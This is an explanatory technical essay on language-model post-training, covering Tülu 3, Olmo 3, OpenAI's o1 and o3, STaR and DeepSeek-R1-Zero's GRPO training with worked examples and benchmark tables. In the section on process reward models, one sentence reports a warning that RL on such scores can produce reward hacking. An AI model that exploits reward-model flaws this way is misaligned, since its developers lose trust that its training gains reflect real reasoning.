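Developers often apply SFT, DPO and RL one after another to the same model. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues described such a pipeline at the Allen Institute for AI in *Tülu 3* (2024) and released its data, code and intermediate models. They started from the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In the RL stage, they rewarded only answers that passed a program's check, a method they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The institute applied the recipe to its own base models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026), Lambert and Timbers treat SFT, DPO and RLVR as the typical open recipe of 2024. They write that by 2026 developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one.

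### The reward rule

RLVR keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, and replaces the reward model with a checking function:

$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Lambert and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, subtracted 10 from the reward for any response that hit the length limit before finishing, and trained with PPO. They describe the method as a simpler form of earlier ones, in which models learned from their own successful reasoning or from the results of running their code. Other researchers had already used such a reward for mathematics alone. Tülu 3 added checkable instructions and made the method one stage in training a general-purpose model.

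The 29,946 prompts came from three sources. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, supplied 7,473, and the program compared the last number in the response with the known answer. MATH, a set of competition problems, supplied 7,500, and the program searched more flexibly for the final answer. The other 14,973 combined ordinary requests with constraints such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs", and each type of constraint had its own checking function.

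The KL penalty slowed the model's drift from its starting point but did little to limit how far it could eventually drift. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the final 8B run, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10/0.05} = e^{200}$. Lambert and colleagues limited the drift by stopping early. They tested the 8B model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on MATH and on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows checkable instructions. Some 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, above the final model's 87.6%, but tended to do worse on other tests.

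### Data and scores at each stage

The SFT stage used about 939,000 prompts, more than a third of them on mathematics. The answers came from people or from strong models such as GPT-4o. For the DPO stage, Lambert and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt from a pool of models, and GPT-4o rated each for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They then paired the highest-rated answer, as the preferred one, with a random lower-rated answer, as the rejected one. This gave about 271,000 pairs for the 8B model, some of which included an answer from the SFT model.

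Tülu 3 used a variant of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, to counter the preference for long answers. In an early trial, the best setting of this variant raised an SFT model's average score from 55.7 to 57.3, while standard DPO lowered it to 55.2. In a later comparison, PPO with a reward model scored close to DPO but took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. Tülu 3 therefore used PPO only for the RLVR stage.

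| Benchmark | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B RLVR | 405B SFT | 405B DPO | 405B RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average of full suite | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

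After SFT, DPO produced the largest gains. It raised the 8B average by 4.1 points, compared with 0.4 for RLVR, and the 8B chat score by 21.1. The chat gain may partly reflect similar preferences in the judge and the training data, since one version of GPT-4 judged the benchmark and another had rated the training answers. At 70B, DPO raised the average from 72.6 to 76.2, already above the 74.1 of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and RLVR left it unchanged. According to Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, Meta post-trained Llama 3 with repeated rounds of SFT and DPO and used its reward model only to filter answers, not for RL.

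SFT probably contributed more than either later stage, but these scores can't confirm it because they don't include the base models. One indication is that replacing Tülu 2's SFT data with the new mix raised the 8B SFT model's average score by about 12 points. Removing only the mathematics data from the new mix lowered the model's GSM8K score from 76.2 to 64.1.

At 8B, RLVR mostly improved the three skills it targeted, raising scores by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH and 1.3 on IFEval. The training problems closely resembled the tests, as Lambert also notes in *Post-training Tutorial*. Choosing the checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores also inflates those two results. The gain in the overall average is hardly larger than chance variation, since five 8B SFT runs that differed only in their random seed had averages between 59.8 and 60.1.

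Lambert and colleagues also held back a set of tests until they had finished the models. On one of them, DeepMind Mathematics, the 8B model scored 32.3 after SFT, 33.0 after DPO and 35.4 after RLVR. DPO had added 10.5 points on MATH but added only 0.7 here, while RLVR added slightly more than it had on MATH. They attribute part of the mismatch to formatting, because the models had learned to write mathematics in LaTeX even when the new test did not call for it. Neither stage changed the 70B model's score by more than half a point. On new kinds of instruction constraints, the 8B model gained 6.3 points from DPO and only 0.4 from RLVR.

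For the 405B model, Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on MATH problems only and stopped after 75 steps for lack of compute. The MATH score rose by 7.4 points, but about half of that gain made up for the 3.5 points the model had just lost during DPO.

### One update from each method

An example shows how SFT, DPO and RL updates differ. Suppose a model can give four answers to a problem, A, B, C and D, and only C and D are correct. Each answer has a score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities. The last three columns show the push on each score from SFT with D as the example answer, from DPO with C preferred to A, and from RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

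| Answer | Probability | SFT on D | DPO, C over A | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| B (wrong) | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.06 |
| C (correct) | 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.12 |
| D (correct) | 0.05 | +0.95 | 0 | +0.04 |

For SFT, the push on the example answer is 1 minus its probability, and the push on each other answer is the negative of its probability. For DPO, the pushes are $0.05 \times (-1, 0, +1, 0)$, where 0.05 is $\beta = 0.1$ times the starting factor of 0.5. For RL, the push on each answer is its probability times $(\text{reward} - 0.2)$, where 0.2 is the average reward, equal to the combined probability of C and D. Only the pattern within each column matters, because developers choose the step size for each method separately.

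SFT lowers the score of C, a correct answer, just because C is not the example. C's probability rises a little at first, since the scores of A and B fall faster. But if training continues on this example alone, D's probability approaches 1 and C's approaches 0.

DPO's loss depends only on the two answers in the pair, so it doesn't penalize B for being wrong or reward D for being right. In a very small step, about 62% of the probability that A loses goes to C, 32% to B and 5% to D. In a real network, likelihood displacement can make the effects on answers outside the pair much larger.

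RL makes both correct answers, C and D, more likely and both wrong ones less likely. It pushes C up three times as strongly as D because the model already gives C three times as often. This advantage compounds over many small steps of the same rule, which bring the model to 81% accuracy, with C at about 75.5% and D at 5.3%. A KL penalty counteracts this, since the ideal policy under the penalty keeps C exactly three times as likely as D.

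These RL figures are averages, and a real batch of eight samples contains D only about a third of the time.

### Olmo 3: the same stages for a reasoning model

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used the three stages to train a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The SFT data had about 2.3 million examples, many with long chains of thought from Alibaba's QwQ-32B or DeepSeek's R1. Alibaba and DeepSeek had trained those models with RL, so Olmo 3 Think was learning from the results of RL before its own RL stage.

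The DPO stage used 200,000 prompts and no judge. The preferred answer always came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Lambert explains the intuition that a model learns more from the difference between the two answers than from their overall quality.

Ettinger and colleagues tested this on a 7B model that had finished SFT and averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. More SFT on the preferred answers lowered the average to 64.5, with a drop on every benchmark, although Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2. DPO on the pairs instead raised the 7B model's average to 72.9. The researchers suspect that the preferred answers were weaker than the reasoning the model had already learned to copy. The four-answer example suggests another possible cause, since SFT also lowers the probability of correct solutions that differ from the one it is given.

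The RL stage used about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, programming, instruction following and chat. Programs checked the answers to the first three kinds of prompt, while another language model scored the chat answers from 0 to 1, so only part of the reward was verifiable. The algorithm was a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. It discarded any group of answers that had all earned the same reward and sampled others in their place. Answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and in the 7B run, generating them took about 14 times as much compute as updating the model.

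Ettinger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers briefly and without a separate chain of thought. The table compares the 7B versions. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFBench tests whether a model follows instruction constraints it was not trained on.

| Benchmark | Think SFT | Think DPO | Think RL | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Instruct RL |
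|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

For Think, SFT produced most of the mathematical ability, and DPO improved it more than RL did. RL most clearly improved instruction following, where DPO had slightly lowered the score.

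### What a stage's gain depends on

Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so its gain depends on the starting point as well as the method. On AIME 2024, RL lowered Think's score by 3 points from 74.6 and raised Instruct's by 20.8 points from 23.5. Both runs used the same algorithm. Instruct had easier problems and a shorter limit on answers, but the larger difference was in the starting scores.

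Instruct's training history further complicates the comparison. Ettinger and colleagues started from the Think SFT model, which scored 69.6, and SFT on short answers then lowered the score to 6.7. RL later raised it to 44.3, but part of that gain may have come from restoring reasoning that the model had already learned and stopped using.

The benefit of a stage can also appear only after a later one. In the DPO stage for Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues limited how much longer the preferred answers could be than the rejected ones. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the model was better after RL. They suggest that shorter answers made better use of the limited space available during RL.

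Separating the stages requires training with and without each one. Lambert and colleagues had tried this on a small scale, starting RLVR on GSM8K from either an SFT or a DPO model. Both reached the same reward in training, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point and usually did worse on the test. Ettinger and colleagues ran a fuller comparison on Olmo 3 Think 7B, with 1,000 steps of RL:

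| | Average without RL | Average with RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 71.9 | 1.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |

Running DPO before RL gave the best final model. It scored higher than the model trained without DPO on eight of ten benchmarks and was within about half a point on the other two. Ettinger and colleagues write that RL yields greater improvements after DPO, but on average it added slightly less after DPO than after SFT alone. The combined gain from DPO and RL was nearly the sum of their separate gains. Each figure comes from a single run, and a third of the final advantage comes from GPQA, a science test that was the noisiest benchmark in their suite.

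The DPO model solved more AIME problems than the SFT model when allowed up to 32 attempts, so DPO did more than make the model consistent on problems it could already solve. It did so even though it made the model's next-token probabilities more concentrated, which could have left RL with less to explore. The comparison does not show whether DPO would help as much after RL, an order some developers use. For example, *Represented but misread* lists the released checkpoints of Apertus 1.5 in the order SFT, RL, DPO and a final alignment stage.

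The length of each stage matters too. Ettinger and colleagues stopped RL on the 32B Think model after 750 steps. They later continued to 2,300 steps, which took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Its score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 on AIME 2025 and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, but fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on AlpacaEval. Performance was still improving when they ran out of compute. The first release therefore didn't show everything RL could add, and the same may be true of Tülu 3's 405B model, which was trained with RL for 75 steps.

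Ettinger and colleagues also trained the base model on instruction data and worked reasoning during midtraining, a late phase of pre-training. In the RLHF Book's *Q&A 3*, Lambert calls midtraining and SFT almost indistinguishable in some ways, since both introduce reasoning behavior. A stage-by-stage comparison that begins with SFT therefore leaves out what midtraining contributed.

Olmo 3 RL-Zero, one of the models examined in *Represented but misread* (2026), helps show what RL does on its own because it skips SFT and DPO. Ettinger and colleagues applied RL directly to the 7B base model, using about 13,300 problems for the mathematics version. That version's AIME scores rose sharply in the first few hundred steps and slowly after that, while a control run with random rewards brought no improvement. They also applied RL to two early base models with different midtraining data. The one midtrained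 on too little reasoning text kept its answers at about the same length and did not learn to backtrack or check its work.

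## OpenAI o1: what was disclosed and what it showed

Language models could write out useful reasoning before anyone trained them to do so with large-scale RL. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put eight worked examples in the prompt without changing the models. This more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did not benefit.

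Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra text helped only by giving the model more computation. Models prompted to write a row of dots before answering, or to write their reasoning after the answer, did about as well as models that answered immediately. The benefit therefore depended on working through the steps before answering.

### Training on self-written reasoning

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned such reasoning into training data. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it answer the questions in a training set. They kept the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the improved model to generate the next round of data. This kind of SFT is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

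On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples and 60.0% when fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning. STaR raised the score to 68.8%. On GSM8K the corresponding scores were 3.1%, 5.8% and 10.1%.

STaR is close to RL. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the policy gradient method without a baseline also trains only on correct answers, raising their probability. STaR differs by using the model's most likely answer instead of a random sample, and by training for many steps on the same batch.

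It also depends on early success, as RL does. The loop stopped improving once the model solved no new training problems. Zelikman and colleagues then showed the model the correct answer to each failed problem, asked for reasoning that led there, and removed the hint before training. This raised the CommonsenseQA score to 72.5% but added only 0.6 points on GSM8K. Bad reasoning can also pass a check of only the final answer, since a random guess on a question with five choices is right 20% of the time.

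### Reward models for single steps

A reward for each step can locate an error that a check of the final answer would miss. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems and used them to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. The product of these probabilities is the solution's score. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, while nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.10 give 0.09.

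Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used this process reward model to pick the best of many solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. The chosen solutions were correct for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On a separate set of recent exam questions, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, the process reward model picked a correct solution for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final results and 61.3% for a majority vote.

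They did not use these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that RL on such scores can lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward model instead of reasoning better.

### What OpenAI said about o1

OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, and the full o1 in December. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited large-scale RL with teaching the model "how to think productively using its chain of thought". OpenAI wrote that o1 learned through RL to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one was not working.

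The o1 system card, a safety report from OpenAI (2024), briefly describes the pre-training data, which included public web pages, material from partners and datasets made in-house. OpenAI lists "reasoning data and scientific literature" among the key public components. The model had therefore seen reasoning text before RL began.

OpenAI did not disclose the RL algorithm, the reward, the problems used in training or the amount of compute. It also did not say whether an SFT stage had taught the model to write long chains of thought before RL. Outsiders can't usually examine o1's reasoning for clues, because OpenAI shows users only a summary. It published a few full examples from o1-preview and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the rest.

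The best clue to o1's training reward comes from a service OpenAI offers to customers. In the December 2024 broadcast *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, OpenAI staff explained that the service grades a model's final answers and reinforces the "lines of thinking" that led to correct ones. OpenAI's Ilan Bigio later linked this method to the training behind o1 and o3, according to a summary of his talk by the conference organizer AI Engineer. This suggests that o1 learned at least partly from outcome rewards, but it doesn't rule out step-level rewards.

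### One attempt, many attempts and re-ranking

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its leading model without long reasoning. The table gives percentages of correct answers, except for Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates its contestants. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
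| AIME 2024, majority of 64 | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| MATH, one attempt | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, majority of 64 | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

OpenAI also reported 93% on AIME for o1, but it got this score by sampling 1,000 answers to each problem and choosing among them with a learned scoring function. The 74.4% is the fairest figure for the model alone. It is also far above the 13.4% that GPT-4o reached by voting over 64 answers, so GPT-4o could not have matched o1 through sampling and voting alone.

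A majority vote over 64 answers can fail, however, on a problem that pass@64 counts as solved. If 5 answers are correct and 20 agree on the same wrong number, the vote fails, but pass@64 requires only one correct answer. OpenAI did not publish pass@k for GPT-4o or for o1's base model, so these scores cannot show whether o1 solves problems that its base model never could, or reliably solves problems that the base model solved rarely.

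The gains varied by subject. On GPQA Diamond, the one-attempt score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. On MMLU, a broad exam that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 88.0% to 90.8%. Human raters preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's for mathematics and programming, but not for some language tasks. One would expect this pattern if the training had mainly improved work that takes many steps.

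### How to read the two compute curves

OpenAI's announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME with one attempt per problem. Accuracy rises with the compute used for RL in one chart and with the compute used for thinking before each answer in the other. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so a straight line means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points.

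In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found that each chart covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more RL raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, and more thinking raised it from about 20% to 80%. Doubling the RL compute therefore added about 5 points, and doubling the thinking compute added about 9. But a developer pays for RL once and for thinking every time the model answers.

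OpenAI (2025) wrote that for o3, the successor to o1, it had increased both RL training compute and the amount of thinking by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains. Ord found that on an AIME chart covering both models, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold, or about 16 points for each tenfold increase.

These increases added little to total training compute because RL began as a small part of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, ten times more RL raises the total by only about 9%. If RL already uses as much as pre-training, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in late 2025 that the period when RL could be scaled with little effect on total compute was nearly over. A year later, however, Lambert (2026) reported in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that post-training, including RL, took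 most of a frontier lab's compute.

The charts can't show how much of o1's improvement came from RL and how much from thinking time, because RL is what makes long thinking useful. Ord compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with the reasoning model 3.7, which was probably derived from it. At the same answer length, the older model scored only slightly below the trend for the newer one. Most of the newer model's advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, which RL had taught it to use productively. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it held o1's thinking time fixed as RL continued, so part of the rise in the training chart may come from longer answers.

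Users can now often choose how much reasoning a model does. Reasoning models have become a standard part of new releases, according to *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models each came with five or six levels of reasoning effort.

### Hand-designed strategies and further RL

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two ways to improve on o1: building a procedure for generating and choosing programs, and training further with RL so that the model does more of the checking itself.

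For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, OpenAI trained o1 further with RL on difficult programming problems and called the result o1-ioi. Each of the six problems had several subtasks, and contestants could make 50 submissions per problem. For each subtask, OpenAI sampled 10,000 programs from o1-ioi, ran them on 256 test inputs that the model had helped create, and grouped programs with identical outputs. It ranked the groups using a learned quality score, with penalties for failed tests, and submitted the best program from the best group.

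With this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which placed it in the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 submissions at random would have scored 156 on average. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, with no selection, o1-ioi scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model could write enough good programs for a gold medal, but the procedure often failed to identify them.

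OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems. It sampled 1,024 programs for each one and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most thinking, which earned 396 points. OpenAI also compared the systems in simulated Codeforces contests:

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, with further RL on programming | 1,807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that failed public tests | 2,092 | 96 |
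| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2,214 | 98 |
| o3, early version | 2,724 | 99.8 |

The extra RL on programming added 134 points to o1's rating, and the selection procedure added another 407. An early o3 without the procedure scored 510 points higher than the full o1-ioi system. When checking an answer was hard, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' outputs on small cases. OpenAI writes that such strategies emerged from RL without anyone designing them. But human programmers commonly test their work this way, so o3 may have seen the technique in pre-training and learned from RL when to use it.

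OpenAI concluded that large-scale RL alone can achieve state-of-the-art results in programming, but the systems in this comparison differed in more than the amount of RL. The version of o3 used for the IOI problems was later than the one tested on Codeforces and had newer training data. Choosing the programs with the most thinking is also a human-designed rule, though a much simpler one. OpenAI did not report how o3 would have scored with 50 random submissions.

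Hand-designed procedures remained useful for other models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) used grouping and ranking to bring gpt-oss-120b to a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines SFT and RL with a procedure that repeatedly refines solutions as the model works.

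o3's training also helped outside contests. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, o1 scored 8.6 percentage points higher than o1-preview, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. OpenAI used no specialized selection procedure on this benchmark.

### What follows without the recipe

The training curve is the best evidence that RL improved o1, because accuracy rose as OpenAI used more compute for RL. The comparison with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, since OpenAI did not say that the two models shared a base model. They may have differed in pre-training data and any SFT as well as in RL. Comparisons between o1 and o3 have the same problem, although The Decoder reported that OpenAI's Nat McAleese attributed o3's advantage to more RL.

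Even the training curve does not show that RL was necessary. OpenAI published no matching curve for SFT on the same problems, using either a stronger model's solutions or o1's own correct ones, as in STaR. Without that comparison, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from RL's objective and how much from sampling many attempts and keeping the good ones.

The starting point of the training curve is also unknown. RL needs some early successes, as OpenAI's customer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* notes. For o1, these could have come from pre-training or from an undisclosed SFT stage, and OpenAI's results fit either explanation. Researchers could begin to examine the question in January 2025, when DeepSeek published the first open account of such training with R1.

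## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1: reasoning from a reward for correct answers

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released two reasoning models in January 2025. R1-Zero went from pre-training to RL without SFT, so its starting point is known, unlike o1's. R1's training had more stages and alternated between SFT and RL. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained both models. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature* that September, adds a long supplement and revises some of the figures.

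### GRPO: comparing answers to the same problem

DeepSeek trained both models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had introduced as a cheaper relative of PPO. In place of PPO's value model, which is usually about as large as the policy itself, GRPO uses the average reward of a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt. It subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

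$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In the earlier group of eight answers, two of them right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each right answer has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. Other groups of eight give other values:

| Right answers in the group | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
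|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and a rare success gets a strong push. A group that is all right or all wrong still teaches the model nothing, because every reward equals the mean. (The standard deviation is then zero as well, and training code usually adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

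The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}, \qquad D_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)} - 1$$

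The ratio $\rho_i$ works as in PPO, and it moves away from 1 because DeepSeek updated the policy several times on each round of samples. In a run on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 batches and made one update on each, so the policy had already changed 15 times before the last batch.

Clipping also limits how far an update lowers the probability of a wrong answer. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a wrong answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has fallen to 0.8 times the old value. If its probability has risen instead, clipping doesn't apply and the update still lowers it. A later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* gives a much looser clip value of 10 for R1, so the ratio can rise to 11 before clipping starts. The lower limit of −9 has no effect because the ratio is never negative.

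The last term, $D_i$, estimates the KL divergence from the reference model. It is zero when the two models give the answer the same probability and positive otherwise. The first part of $D_i$ averages 1 over the policy's own samples and cancels the −1 at the end, so the average of $D_i$ is exactly the reverse KL. DeepSeek kept this penalty weak. In the Qwen2.5-32B run, $\beta$ was 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited only the drift since the last replacement.

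PPO usually subtracts its KL penalty from the reward at every token, so a long answer accumulates more of it. Guo and colleagues think this can discourage long answers, and GRPO avoids the problem by keeping the penalty out of the reward. Another reason they give for dropping the value model is that it has to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, which is hard when the language model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

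A small comparison on MATH problems fits this explanation. PPO did much worse than GRPO at the usual setting of $\lambda$, a parameter that controls how much the advantage relies on the value model's predictions for later parts of the answer. When Guo and colleagues changed $\lambda$ so that PPO used the actual final reward instead, PPO came close to GRPO. GRPO's benefit in this test was therefore mostly practical, because it saves the memory for a second network and the effort of tuning it.

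### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek started R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek put each problem into a short template that described a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant first reasons and then answers, with markers around each part. The template had no instructions to reflect or to use a particular strategy, so that DeepSeek could observe what RL produced without such hints.

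The reasoning problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. A program could check the answers to all of them. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. A right final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, while code had to pass a set of tests. A separate format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between the markers. No part of the reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound. The science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess would be right 12.5% to 25% of the time.

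Over about 10,000 training steps, R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The preprint reported 71.0%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over 64 answers. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base with conventional post-training, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 make a cleaner comparison than o1 and GPT-4o, which may have had different base models.

The gains came mostly on hard problems. On MATH, accuracy on the three easiest of the five difficulty levels reached 90% to 95% early in training and stayed there. Accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on the fourth level and from about 55% to 90% on the hardest.

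Some of these problems could have appeared in the pre-training data. Guo and colleagues removed texts that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question, including about six million in mathematics. They acknowledge that this doesn't catch paraphrases. But R1 later solved 75% of AIME 2025, which took place after its training, so memorized answers cannot explain most of its ability.

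R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. The model also began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. The preprint's best-known example is an algebra problem with nested square roots. An intermediate version of the model squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and then broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" for the researchers as well as for the model.

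To measure the change, Guo and colleagues had three people draw up a list of ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". By the end of training, the model used these words five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look. The answers also became much longer, so the words could appear more often without making up a larger share of the text. The list includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses. A change in the training settings might also explain the late rise of "wait". According to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy then jumped.

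### How a reward for the answer changes the reasoning

The reward in this run depended on the end of the response, but the text before it changed most. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a small example can show how a habit such as checking becomes more common.

Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a problem and checks its work in eight of them. Four of the checked answers and two of the unchecked ones are right. Since 6 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one has −0.77. The advantages total about +2.07 for the checked answers and −2.07 for the unchecked ones. The words that begin a check appear only in the checked answers, so the update makes those words more likely. If all 16 answers share an opening sentence, their effects on its probability cancel out.

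Checking makes an answer longer, and it is most useful when a solution has many steps. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 97% of the time, it gets all 20 right 54% of the time. If checking lets it find and fix half of its errors, its accuracy rises to 98.5% on each step and 74% on the whole solution. The extra text doesn't lower the reward unless the response reaches the length limit before giving an answer. RL can therefore reinforce long stretches of extra reasoning that help only slightly more often than they hurt.

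A rare habit spreads slowly at first. In the simple setting of the four-answer example, the push on an option is proportional to its probability and to how far its average reward exceeds the model's average. With only two options, checking and not checking, the push on checking is about 25 times as strong when the model checks half its answers as when it checks 1% of them. We would therefore expect a long period of little change followed by a rapid rise, which offers another explanation for the history of "wait".

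The problems that the model learns from also change during training. Once it solves an easy problem every time, all the answers in that problem's group have an advantage of zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. The model then learns from the harder problems that remain, where long reasoning is more likely to determine whether the answer is correct.

The same process also reinforces any other features that correct answers happen to have. R1-Zero often mixed Chinese and English within one chain of thought, and its reward did not penalize this. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mixing came from the pre-training data, which was mostly in those two languages.

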